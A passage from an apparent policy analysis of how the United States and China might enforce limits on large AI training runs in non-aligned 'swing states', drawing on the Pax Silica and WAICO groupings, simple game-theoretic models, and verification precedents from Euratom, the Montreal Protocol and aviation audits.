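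Aarne and Petrie also describe a chip that both blocs would control wherever it went. It would contain two security processors, one from each bloc, and would lock if the processors disagreed. Officials would have less need to decide which bloc the chip belonged to. But both blocs would have to trust the casing around the processors and inspect each other's production. That might be harder to arrange than joint raids, and the design would do nothing about chips already in use.

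A register's accuracy also depends on the inspections used to check it. Super Micro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers at an inspection in August 2025. Prosecutors claim that the inspectors saw dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China, according to EconoTimes. Auditors would have to test the machines and return without much warning. In the Malaysian example, they would need the Malaysian government's permission, which neither the United States nor China could promise.

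## States that belong to neither bloc

Malaysia could turn both powers' auditors away because it hasn't placed itself in either sphere. Its data centers run largely on American chips and have many Chinese customers, and its government wants to keep both. Malaysia is a *swing state*, a country with significant computing capacity or ambitions that depends on both powers or refuses to align with either. Capacity matters as much as dependence because many poor countries buy technology from both powers, but few have the chips or electricity for a large training run.

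An ally with its own regulator poses a different problem from a swing state. Germany might refuse an American instruction because European law gives the decision to someone else. But Germany relies on NATO for its defense, so it is very unlikely to respond to American pressure by inviting Beijing to supervise its data centers, as a swing state can threaten to do. Caixin Global puts Europe in the same position as Singapore because the EU signed an American-led declaration in the same month that it proposed laws to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. That comparison seems right about Europe's trade but not about its security.

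### Six countries with two suppliers

The United Arab Emirates probably has the most compute at stake. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with 200 megawatts planned for 2026. The partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42. If those 200 megawatts powered 100,000 H100s, about as many chips as OpenAI's Texas site runs on similar power, the campus could pass MIRI's limit in about seven hours.

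G42 once relied on Chinese equipment, but it agreed to remove it while seeking American chips, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. Some of its software still uses Chinese technology. In 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released a reasoning model built on Alibaba's published Qwen weights. The UAE has plenty of its own money, and its investment company MGX owns part of OpenAI. Most of the UAE's public promises on AI are to Washington, including one to finance American data centers at least as large as those it builds at home.

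Saudi Arabia has spread its purchases more widely. Its foreign minister and the American secretary of state signed a Strategic AI Partnership in November 2025, according to their governments' *Joint Statement* (2025). The Commerce Department then approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to Humain, the kingdom's state-owned AI company, on condition that the company meet security and reporting requirements. Alibaba and Huawei also sell cloud services from data centers in the kingdom, and the national oil company, Aramco, has run DeepSeek's models in its own data centers. Aramco's venture fund has invested in Zhipu, another Chinese developer.

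India depends less on China than the other five do. Most of the more than 38,000 AI chips in the government's subsidized pool are Nvidia's, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon are spending tens of billions of dollars on Indian data centers. India began banning Chinese apps and screening Chinese investment in 2020, though a minister said in 2025 that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. It has promised to work with the United States against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. India counts as a swing state mainly because it has long refused to let other countries police it.

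Malaysia's data centers, many of them in the southern state of Johor, serve American cloud companies as well as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that a national AI system would run on Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's model, but her office soon withdrew the remarks. Two months later Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship advanced American AI chips, after Washington complained that some were being sent on to China. Both episodes suggest Malaysia takes American pressure seriously, though it hasn't cut off its Chinese customers.

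Singapore is a financial center where American and Chinese cloud providers both operate. Its sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested in Anthropic, but in 2025 its national program for Southeast Asian language models switched its main base model from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen. Caixin Global argues that a ban on Chinese models would hollow out Singapore's economy and would not work anyway, because anyone can download them.

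Indonesia uses both American and Chinese technology for AI. The telecom company Indosat buys Nvidia's chips, while GoTo, the largest Indonesian internet company, has moved to Alibaba's and Tencent's clouds. Indosat and GoTo together built a family of Indonesian language models on weights published by Google and Meta. Indonesia is also the world's largest source of nickel, and Chinese companies own much of the industry that refines it.

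Daily Sabah's *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* argues that states now choose sides separately on each layer of the technology, from minerals to models. This gives the two powers unequal leverage, because the United States can withhold the next shipment of chips, while China can't take back Qwen from people who have already downloaded it. China may therefore have less power to stop a project in these countries than its presence there suggests, at least until it has advanced chips to sell.

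### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Each power now leads a group of states that looks like the beginning of a sphere. Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to data centers. It began in December 2025 with seven countries, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and Singapore, and had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The UAE and India joined early in 2026, but Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Indonesia have not signed. A separate AI Opportunity Statement has 35 signatories, including Bahrain, which has not been admitted to Pax Silica.

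*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, commits its signatories to very little. It is full of phrases like "we encourage" and "we seek". The closest it comes to enforcement is a sentence on the importance of cooperating to enforce each member's own policies for protecting sensitive technology. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States, though he still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

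The AI Opportunity Statement would be an awkward basis for enforcing limits on AI. In the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories support regulation that promotes innovation and want to expand access to compute. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, said at the June 2026 summit that governments shouldn't approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). If Washington later asked the same governments to close data centers, they could reasonably object that they had joined to expand access to compute.

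China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine governments signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Pakistan, South Africa and Indonesia. WAICO had 38 members a month later, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Any sovereign state can join. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and cooperation centers for Southeast Asia, Africa and the BRICS group of emerging economies. But Daily Sabah reports that the organization had no budget mechanism and no binding standards, and that some members' parliaments had not yet approved membership.

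Neither grouping limits training runs. A government could keep all its promises to both and still host a covered project.

#### Kazakhstan in both

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026 and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published on October 22, found no other country that belonged to both. (In August Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* (2026) had put the number at "a handful", but named only Kazakhstan.)

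Kazakhstan's two national supercomputers use Nvidia's H200 chips, and the first opened late because the government had to wait for an American export license. An American developer, Firebird, plans a $10 billion data center complex in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz, which the Kazakh AI minister says will run 100,000 chips. Kazakhstan's two main Kazakh-language models are built on Meta's published weights, and Chinese companies supply other parts of the system. Oil makes up about half of the country's exports, and RUSI says the government hopes AI will become an export industry too.

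If the Ekibastuz complex opens as described, Kazakhstan will have more AI chips than several rich American allies have now. This is a reason to judge swing states by their plans as well as their current compute.

### The demand to choose one side

On August 14, 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they couldn't also belong to China's framework. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote in the draft, according to the Reuters story, which Prothom Alo ran as *US to tell dozens of partner countries to pick sides*. The draft didn't name China. An American official told Reuters it was hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one system while joining a Chinese initiative that promoted a rival one.

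It is less clear that Washington delivered the warning. The draft was undated, Reuters couldn't find out when the letter would go out or whether officials would change it first, and the State Department declined to comment. Caixin Global says Singapore received a letter in August telling it to choose, three months after American officials assured it that joining Pax Silica didn't require a choice. Reuters hasn't confirmed this.

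The threat doesn't seem to have persuaded the countries it most concerned. bne IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) describes Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan as openly critical of the idea. Uzbekistan has signed up to WAICO and also wants more cooperation with the United States. Kazakhstan was still in both groupings in late October.

One advantage of forcing countries to choose between the United States and China is that each country would have a known enforcer. But under the draft letter, countries would choose a supplier and a political partner, not an inspector. A country that chose China because of this demand might put its data centers beyond the reach of American inspectors before Beijing had agreed to send its own.

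### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had already tried to sort countries into three tiers by how much it trusted them, under its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically none. Every other country was in the middle tier and could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with higher limits for companies that met strict security standards. A government could double its country's allowance by agreeing to match American export and security rules.

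All six countries described above were in the middle tier, as were Poland and Portugal, which are NATO allies and EU members, so the tiers only roughly separated close allies from swing states. The rule also wasn't designed specifically to prevent dangerous training runs. A country that used its full allowance of 50,000 H100s at a single site could pass MIRI's limit in about 14 hours.

When the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it, the Commerce Department said it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The administration preferred to bargain with one government at a time, and the deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia followed. Bargaining lets Washington ask more of a country that wants more chips. But other buyers can see what each country got, so a government that accepted strict inspection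 may feel cheated if its neighbor later gets the same chips without it. The export rule of November 2026, with its licenses for five named countries, brought back some of the earlier rule's sorting of countries.

### What the June 2026 cutoff did to American credibility

On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had told Anthropic that the models might be compromised and fall into the wrong hands. Anthropic suspended access worldwide in response, and the government lifted the ban later that month.

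The reaction was strongest among allies. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the United States had a real "kill-switch" and was more than willing to use it, according to The Straits Times' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech*. Asian technology executives used the interruption to advertise their own products. In a July 16 cable, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to answer that there was no "magic button" and that a pause in narrow uses was not a kill switch. He sent these instructions worldwide, which suggests the complaints had become a diplomatic problem.

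Less than two weeks after the cutoff, 35 governments signed the AI Opportunity Statement, and the EU signed the Pax Silica Declaration, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records. They may have decided before June 12 to sign, and signing required little of them. The cutoff clearly hurt confidence in American supply, but it doesn't seem to have driven any government out of the American grouping.

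In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) expects other countries to be reluctant when Washington asks them to stop using Chinese models, because American models might become unavailable overnight for undisclosed reasons. Nobody can switch off a published Chinese model. But this advantage may not last, since MacCarthy also reports that Beijing is moving toward keeping its most capable models closed and restricting them to approved users.

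Unexplained cutoffs also weaken the threat of a cutoff as a penalty. Let A be the value of American supply to a swing state and c the cost of obeying the agreed limits. Let q be the chance that the state loses its supply if it breaks them, and r the chance that it loses its supply even if it obeys. Obeying pays when

(q − r)A > c.

With invented values of 10 for A, 3 for c and 0.5 for q, the state obeys only if r is below 0.2. If an episode like the one in June raises the state's estimate of r from 0.1 to 0.25, it stops obeying, although the penalty for disobedience hasn't changed. Washington could avoid this by promising that any state that passes its inspections will keep its supply, but it could then no longer act as it did in June.

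### How competition for a swing state removes inspection

The two powers might both want a swing state inspected and still leave it uninspected, because requiring inspection makes an offer less attractive. Each power can offer chips, loans and models with or without inspection. In a simple game, winning the state as a partner is worth 6 to either power. If both make the same kind of offer, each has an even chance of winning. If only one waives inspection, it wins for certain. A win without inspection creates a danger that lowers both powers' payoffs by 2, wherever the resulting project causes harm.

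Each cell gives the American result first and the Chinese result second.

| | China keeps inspection | China waives inspection |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps inspection** | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **United States waives inspection** | 4, −2 | 1, 1 |

If the United States and China both keep inspection, each has a half chance of winning 6, which is worth 3. If only the United States waives it, the United States wins 6 and loses 2, leaving 4, while China wins nothing and still faces the danger. If both waive it, each expects 3 from the contest but loses 2 because the winner won't inspect, leaving 1.

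Washington does better by waiving inspection whatever Beijing does. If Beijing insists on inspection, waiving it gets Washington 4 instead of 3, and if Beijing waives it, 1 instead of −2. The same is true for Beijing, so both waive inspection and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. This can happen without either being reckless or dishonest, because each may think the danger is real and still prefer that a dangerous state be its own partner rather than its rival's.

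The result depends on how severe the danger is. If an uninspected project reduced each power's payoff by 4 instead of 2, a power that waived inspection alone would end up with a payoff of only 2, so it would prefer to inspect if it expected its rival to inspect too. If it expected its rival to waive inspection, it would also waive it. Greater fear of AI therefore makes cooperation possible in this game but doesn't guarantee it.

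#### Common minimum terms

The two powers could agree to supply a large data center in a swing state only if the center meets a shared set of basic conditions. The owner might have to identify its large tenants, admit inspectors at short notice, and accept a local law that lets the police cut off the electricity. The two powers would still compete on price, loans and the quality of their models, so the state would keep most of the benefit of dealing with both. In the game, such an agreement removes the option of waiving inspection and leaves each power with a payoff of 3.

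Each power would still be tempted to break the agreement. A penalty above 1 would deter a power that expected its rival to comply, but the penalty would have to exceed 3 to deter one that expected its rival to cheat. Repetition may also help, because if the powers expect to compete for many states, each can threaten to waive inspection in every later contest once the other has done so. Complying is then in a power's interest if each contest matters to it at least a third as much as the one before. But the threat works only if each power can see when the other waives inspection. A power could also promise inspection but police the state lightly, sending inspectors who never look hard.

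Nuclear suppliers had this problem in the 1970s. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors and the technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. American companies couldn't match the offer because their government wouldn't let them sell the sensitive parts. That same year the main suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London, and in 1978 they published common guidelines that required safeguards on their exports. The German sale went ahead anyway, although Brazil completed only a small part of the program. Suppliers seem to find it easier to agree on common terms before they sign big contracts.

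For now, the AI contest is less even than in the game, because China has few leading chips to export. If Washington would win the state nine times out of ten when both powers inspected, keeping inspection would be worth 5.4 to Washington, which would have no reason to waive it while China also inspected. This may be why Washington could tighten its chip rules in November 2026 without obviously losing customers to Beijing. Washington can offer more in a negotiation over minimum terms today than it will be able to once Huawei can fill large foreign orders.

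### The objection from sovereignty

A swing state can object to the whole arrangement on principle. Two governments that other countries didn't elect would decide which of them polices whom, and would set limits that preserved their own lead in AI. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. A leader with that view could see an agreement between Washington and Beijing to freeze AI development as a way to keep other countries consumers permanently.

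India raised the same objection to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it has never signed. After India's tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, called the treaty's exception for five nuclear powers "nuclear apartheid". India could make a similar charge against an AI agreement that let American and Chinese companies run licensed projects but didn't let Indian companies do the same.

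Beijing would find the objection especially awkward. In a July 2026 position paper, it declared that all countries have the right to choose their own path in digital technology. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes China's ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI. Many of WAICO's members presumably joined because they didn't want Washington to make the rules, and they might leave if Beijing signed a document that assigned some of them to an American sphere.

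Washington has already met resistance from the Philippines, a treaty ally. In May 2026 the head of a Philippine development agency said the United States had asked for a planned Pax Silica industrial zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff, and that Manila had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was to give investors legal certainty. The Philippine government wanted the zone, so a request to shut something down would probably meet more resistance.

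#### Buying consent

The usual reply is that no country has to be assigned to a bloc, because the two powers can offer countries incentives to join. Both MIRI's draft agreement and Plan A include such incentives. India's history partly supports this reply. In 2008 the nuclear suppliers, including China, agreed to let their companies sell reactors and fuel to India even though it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, India opened 14 of its 22 power reactors to international inspectors, but it kept the other eight and its weapons program closed.

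Paying these states in compute might be fairly cheap. At the rental price of $2 an hour assumed earlier, 50,000 H100s would cost about $876 million a year. Giving that many to each of the six countries for a year would cost about $5.3 billion, or roughly half a percent of what companies and governments were expected to spend on data centers in 2026. But the UAE and Saudi Arabia can afford their own chips and would probably ask for things the powers value more, such as a say in setting the limits or a guarantee of supply.

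Paying a country to join the agreement addresses the complaint about consent only if the country can refuse without ruining itself. If the two powers control nearly all the chips and supply them only to countries in the agreement, the offer is closer to an ultimatum. Payment also doesn't address the complaint that two countries write the rules for everyone. Giving other countries seats on the body that changes the list of covered projects would address it better, but each new seat would slow changes to the list.

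### Four ways to supervise a swing state

The table compares four arrangements. The last column is a judgment about which countries might accept each one, and none of those countries has accepted one.

| Arrangement | Who inspects | Effect on the competition | Where it might work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment to one sphere | One leading power | Ends it if the other power stops bidding | The UAE |
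| Shared supervision | Both powers | Ends it, since neither can waive inspection alone | Singapore or Malaysia |
| Neutral inspector | A body neither power controls | Ends it if both supply only inspected sites | India or Indonesia |
| Self-policing for access | The state itself | Continues unless both powers demand the same evidence | The UAE or Singapore |

Assigning each state to one power is the simplest arrangement, and it fits best where that power already supplies nearly all the compute. The UAE might accept American supervision because its largest campus depends on American companies. The method is harder to apply to Indonesia, whose membership of WAICO would suggest a Chinese enforcer but whose leading chips come from the United States. China would also want something in exchange for giving up a rich market, perhaps the supervision of another country, and the bargaining would then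 resemble the old spheres of influence that swing states fear.

Under shared supervision, a data center would need approval from both powers and admit inspectors from both, so neither would have sole control over the host country. But this would bring back most of the difficulties of joint enforcement. OpenAI is a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus, and the United States is very unlikely to allow Chinese inspectors near a building that may hold OpenAI's model weights. Shared supervision is more plausible at sites where neither power's leading developers keep their best models, though those developers could later become tenants.

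A proud government would more readily admit a neutral inspector. MacCarthy proposes something similar for finished models, with a neutral technical body setting standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and authorized auditors testing American and Chinese models against them. The swing states might inspect one another's data centers. Brazil and Argentina, which had both rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, set up a joint agency in 1991 under which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects the sites. Both countries joined the treaty later in the decade.

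Emirati inspectors in Singapore might likewise be more welcome than Americans, and they would know that Singaporean inspectors were coming to Abu Dhabi. But they would need to be highly skilled, and the United States and China compete for the same engineers. Brazilian and Argentine inspectors had a strong reason to look carefully because each country was the other's main nuclear worry, whereas Singapore has much less reason to fear an Emirati training run.

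At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, the UAE offered to police itself with a system, built on technology from G42, that would show where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. The system would use continuous cryptographic tracking instead of periodic audits, according to MENA Startup Digest's *UAE, Qatar, and Bahrain Sign Key US-Led Pact*. The UAE presented it as a possible model for other partner countries. A government that wants chips badly enough may therefore volunteer for more monitoring than a rival's inspectors could impose on it.

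But G42 would be tracking chips that it operates itself. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* lists the company and its subsidiary Core42 as members of the Emirati government's delegation. If the government decided to hide a project, the people running the tracking system would probably be involved. The proposal also covers only American chips, so it would miss a cluster of Huawei chips, and "authorized" means authorized by Washington. Beijing would have no reason to rely on the system unless it could test the records too, and to allow that, the UAE would have to persuade the Americans to let it show China where their chips are.

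## How each power could check the other's policing from outside

China would have far greater doubts about American policing than about an Emirati tracking system. Under divided enforcement, Washington might report that it had closed one data center, cleared a second and found no others worth investigating. Beijing could confirm the closure by using satellites to check whether the building still gave off heat, but it would need another way to judge the search for other data centers.

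Rivals have tested such claims before without taking part in the policing. An international agency has rechecked the nuclear inspections that a group of American allies carried out on themselves, and scientists have traced a banned gas to the region that released it.

### Euratom and the objection to self-inspection

In 1958 six West European countries founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, whose inspectors make sure that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use. The United States supplied some of that material and let Euratom check it. Sterling Cole, the American who first ran the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), fought this decision. He thought that self-inspection undermined his agency and that other regions would demand the same privilege.

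The Soviet Union, which feared a West German bomb, raised the same objection during the negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Euratom's inspectors came from West Germany and its allies. The Euratom countries didn't want a second set of inspectors in their plants. The treaty left room for a compromise by letting countries reach agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group. The five Euratom members without nuclear weapons signed the treaty in 1969 but would not ratify it until they had a satisfactory agreement. They got one in 1973, after seven rounds of talks, and it took effect in 1977.

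Under *The Text of the Agreement* (IAEA document INFCIRC/193, 1973), Euratom continues to inspect its members and the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings. The IAEA must make some measurements of its own but also take account of how effective Euratom's system is. Fischer's *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, written for the agency's bulletin, describes the planned procedure. Euratom checks the plant operators' accounts and sends the IAEA monthly reports. At most reactors, inspectors mainly look after seals and cameras. At plants that process uranium or plutonium in bulk, Euratom takes samples and the IAEA takes duplicates of some, chosen at random. Fischer calls the IAEA's sampling a "thin" layer over Euratom's "fatter" one. IAEA inspectors also attend some of Euratom's inspections, where they only observe if that is enough.

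A neutral body could recheck AI enforcement in a similar way. Suppose Washington reports 200 cases that it has closed or dismissed, and the body reopens 30 of them at random. If American officials falsified ten cases, the body has about an 81 percent chance of reopening at least one of them. If they falsified only one, the chance is 15 percent. Random checks would expose habitual light policing much more reliably than a single favor to a national champion, though the single favor might do more damage. The body could reduce this weakness by always reopening the cases that involve the most chips. Neither method would cover violations for which American officials never opened a case.

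INFCIRC/193 also has a useful rule about obstruction. If the IAEA's board finds that the agency can't verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, the board can report this to the United Nations, after giving the country concerned a chance to reassure it. The agency doesn't have to prove that any material was diverted. With a similar rule for AI, a power couldn't escape blame just by keeping poor records.

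#### Duplicated work and lighter checks on the strong

The agreement required the two inspectorates to avoid unnecessary duplication, but the IAEA still had to reach its own conclusions. The two often sent inspectors to the same plant to measure the same material. In 1992 they agreed to share more equipment and to have one inspector do jobs that two had been doing. An AI agreement would probably involve some of the same duplication, at least until the checkers learned how far they could rely on each regulator.

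The nuclear-armed members, Britain and France, had separate agreements with the IAEA, according to NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit. The agency could inspect civilian plants that the two governments offered, but neither country had to prove that it wasn't making bombs. The full system therefore applied to West Germany and Italy but not to Britain and France, which most resemble the leading powers in an AI agreement. Washington and Beijing might likewise accept such a system for their partners long before they accepted it for themselves.

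#### Accounting for chip-hours

Nuclear inspectors can check a plant through its accounts because uranium that enters must come out, stay inside or be missing. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar method for chips. The owner of a data center keeps a register of what its chips have done. A verifier confirms parts of the register, for example by repeating some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

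At the speed assumed earlier, 10²⁴ operations take about 700,000 H100 chip-hours. A data center with 5,000 H100s has 3.6 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so its owner would have to account for about 80 percent of them. The owner of a 100,000-chip data center would have to account for about 99 percent. Even then, a developer might combine the unexplained hours from several sites or months. Scher and Thiergart also think it would be difficult to obtain computers that both governments trust.

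### How air measurements exposed a banned gas

Manufacturers once widely used CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, in refrigeration and insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments had to end production by 2010 and report any production to a United Nations secretariat, and they reported that they had ended it. The amount of CFC-11 in the air should then have fallen faster, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly, according to *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) from NOAA, the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency. NOAA runs one of the two networks that measure the gas at remote sites around the world.

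In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) estimated that global CFC-11 emissions averaged about 56,000 tonnes a year from 2008 to 2012 and 69,000 from 2014 to 2018, a rise of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 7,000. When scientists first announced the increase in 2018, they knew only that some of it came from eastern Asia.

A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) narrowed down the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They traced polluted air to its origin using frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, along with models of the wind. Emissions from eastern mainland China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, which was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Most of the rise came from around Shandong and Hebei,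 two provinces where local officials had also protected factories from the campaign against air pollution.

Neither measuring station was in China, so Beijing could not have kept the scientists out. China's own inspectors had been looking for illegal production since late 2018, but Montzka and colleagues note that the inspectors found only small amounts compared with the measured emissions. Without the air measurements, other governments might have taken those inspections as evidence that the problem was small.

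World emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000. Eastern China's were about 15,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2017 and 5,000 in 2019, slightly below their level before the violation. The public announcement came about five years after the extra emissions began, and emissions returned to normal about a year later. Scientists published confirmation in 2021.

Public exposure may not be the only reason emissions fell. NOAA reports that emissions of related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China fell during 2017 and 2018, so the decline may have started before the announcement. Montzka and colleagues think stricter enforcement after 2017, in China and elsewhere, probably explains the drop.

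The measurements showed that policing had failed in two provinces but not why. Local officials might have protected the factories or not known about them. Other governments didn't need to know the reason, because they could see whether emissions fell. But nobody has traced the rest of the global increase, because too few monitoring stations are near the regions it might have come from. By 2020 the illegal production had also added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 held in products, mostly foam, which will leak for years. Similarly, a prohibited AI model would still exist after the data center where it was trained had closed.

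China's government also had little to gain from cheap insulating foam. If the factories had given it a military advantage, it might have hidden them better and taken longer to close them.

### What AI projects reveal from a distance

A rival could find some traces of a training run without access, though a run releases no gas that the rival could measure from a neighboring island. The delays in the table are rough judgments.

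| Trace | Failure of policing it could reveal | What it would miss | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of a large data center | An unlicensed site that nobody stopped | What the chips will do | None, since building takes many months |
| Heat and power use | A site still running after its reported closure | Training at a site that also serves customers | Days to weeks |
| Chip sales records | Chips that vanished or crossed into the other sphere | Chips sold before the records began | Months to years |
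| Published models | A finished run above the limit | Models that developers keep private | Weeks to months after training |
| Use of small clusters or existing chips | Secret training, if an insider talks | Nearly everything else | Years, or never |
| New algorithms | Banned research, if somebody publishes or leaks it | Research that stays secret | Years, or never |

Large clusters are much easier to detect by their power use than small ones. OpenAI's Texas site uses roughly two kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips, enough to pass MIRI's limit in a month, would draw about two megawatts, an ordinary amount for a factory. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that power use would distinguish training from other work if a government were trying to hide the difference, though they think temporary access to the code might help.

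A published model gives much better evidence, but too late. As a rule of thumb, a training run uses six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, the model trains on. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 5.6 trillion tokens, would have used about 10²⁴ operations. Anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters, but outsiders may have to estimate the tokens from the developer's statements or the model's performance. If a Chinese developer published such a model, American officials might know within weeks that China had failed to enforce the limit, but nobody could recall the copies.

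Sales records would be more useful if chips' locations could be verified. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that answer signals from servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometers of the server. This could show that a chip had left its sphere without revealing its exact location. But the method requires new chips or an added processor, and someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

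Existing chips are the hardest to check from a distance. One option is to divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The groups could run models for customers but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart like this method because inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code. However, it isn't enough to enforce MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, which a single group of 128 H100s could reach in less than eight months.

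To detect small clusters and work on algorithms, a rival would depend mostly on spies and informants. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite a treaty against them, until defectors exposed the program. The treaty had no inspectors. In 2002 an opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work, and IAEA inspections followed. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work for AI too. But an American engineer who told Beijing about a secret project could go to prison for espionage, so an agreement would need a neutral office that employees could lawfully contact.

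### Auditing the regulator instead of the developer

*Jurisdictional certification*, which Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 for civilian AI, is a way to examine policing directly. An international body would set standards for regulating AI and certify the countries that met them, rather than companies or models. Member countries would then refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, or to sell specialized chips to those countries. Wasil and colleagues note that several proposals for international AI institutions include the certification of national regulators.

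If the United States and China each enforced AI rules in their own bloc, auditors could check whether a regulator has enough inspectors and the legal power to close a data center. The regulator's case files might also help them tell whether it polices lightly by choice or because it lacks the capacity to do more, which satellite images can't show.

Aviation already works partly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits national regulators, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses the regulators of countries whose airlines fly to the United States. In May 2021 the FAA decided that Mexico's regulator fell short of international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but couldn't add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. This put pressure on the regulator without requiring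 the FAA to inspect every Mexican aircraft.

An audit is better at measuring a regulator's ability than its willingness to offend a particular company. The FAA was one of the most respected regulators in the world when it approved Boeing's 737 MAX, but congressional investigators later found that it had left too much of the safety review to Boeing. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. China could protect its own passengers this way without the FAA's agreement, but it would have no such defense against a dangerous training run in Texas.

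Certification would also be hard to enforce against the leading powers. An international body might refuse to certify a country that needed imported chips, but it could hardly cut off the United States from American chips. Certification seems more useful for deciding which allies and swing states can police themselves. Trager and colleagues also limited their proposal to civilian AI, so even a perfect audit could miss a military project the regulator had no authority to inspect.

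### The price of delay

An audit every few years, or a measurement that takes five years, may produce findings too late to matter. Gan has calculated how much time two countries would have during a pause in frontier AI. In the main example, the pause lasts 36 months and one country starts six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes its research, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes.

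Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats after one year therefore needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that cheats after two years needs only 5.7, even though the gap in capability looks the same throughout. A check that takes ten months to find a breach is fast enough when the pause begins but too slow a year later.

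Faster detection costs more. Let w be the number of months in which a response would still be useful, and m the average number of findings per month that the monitoring would produce if there was a breach. The chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). With Gan's payoffs, deterrence requires

mw ≥ 0.383.

As the response window w shrinks, monitoring m has to rise. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating, which limits m to about 0.056 in the example. At that limit, w must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that, enough monitoring would cost each country more than the agreement is worth to it.

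The table gives the latest month in which Gan finds that cooperation can be sustained, depending on the cost of monitoring and how long a country takes to respond after finding a breach.

| Monitoring cost | Immediate response | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the original | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Original | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the original | Never | Never | Never |

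The figure of 31.8 marks the point where the model no longer applies, not a breakdown. Too little of the pause remains by then for a secret advance to succeed before the scheduled restart.

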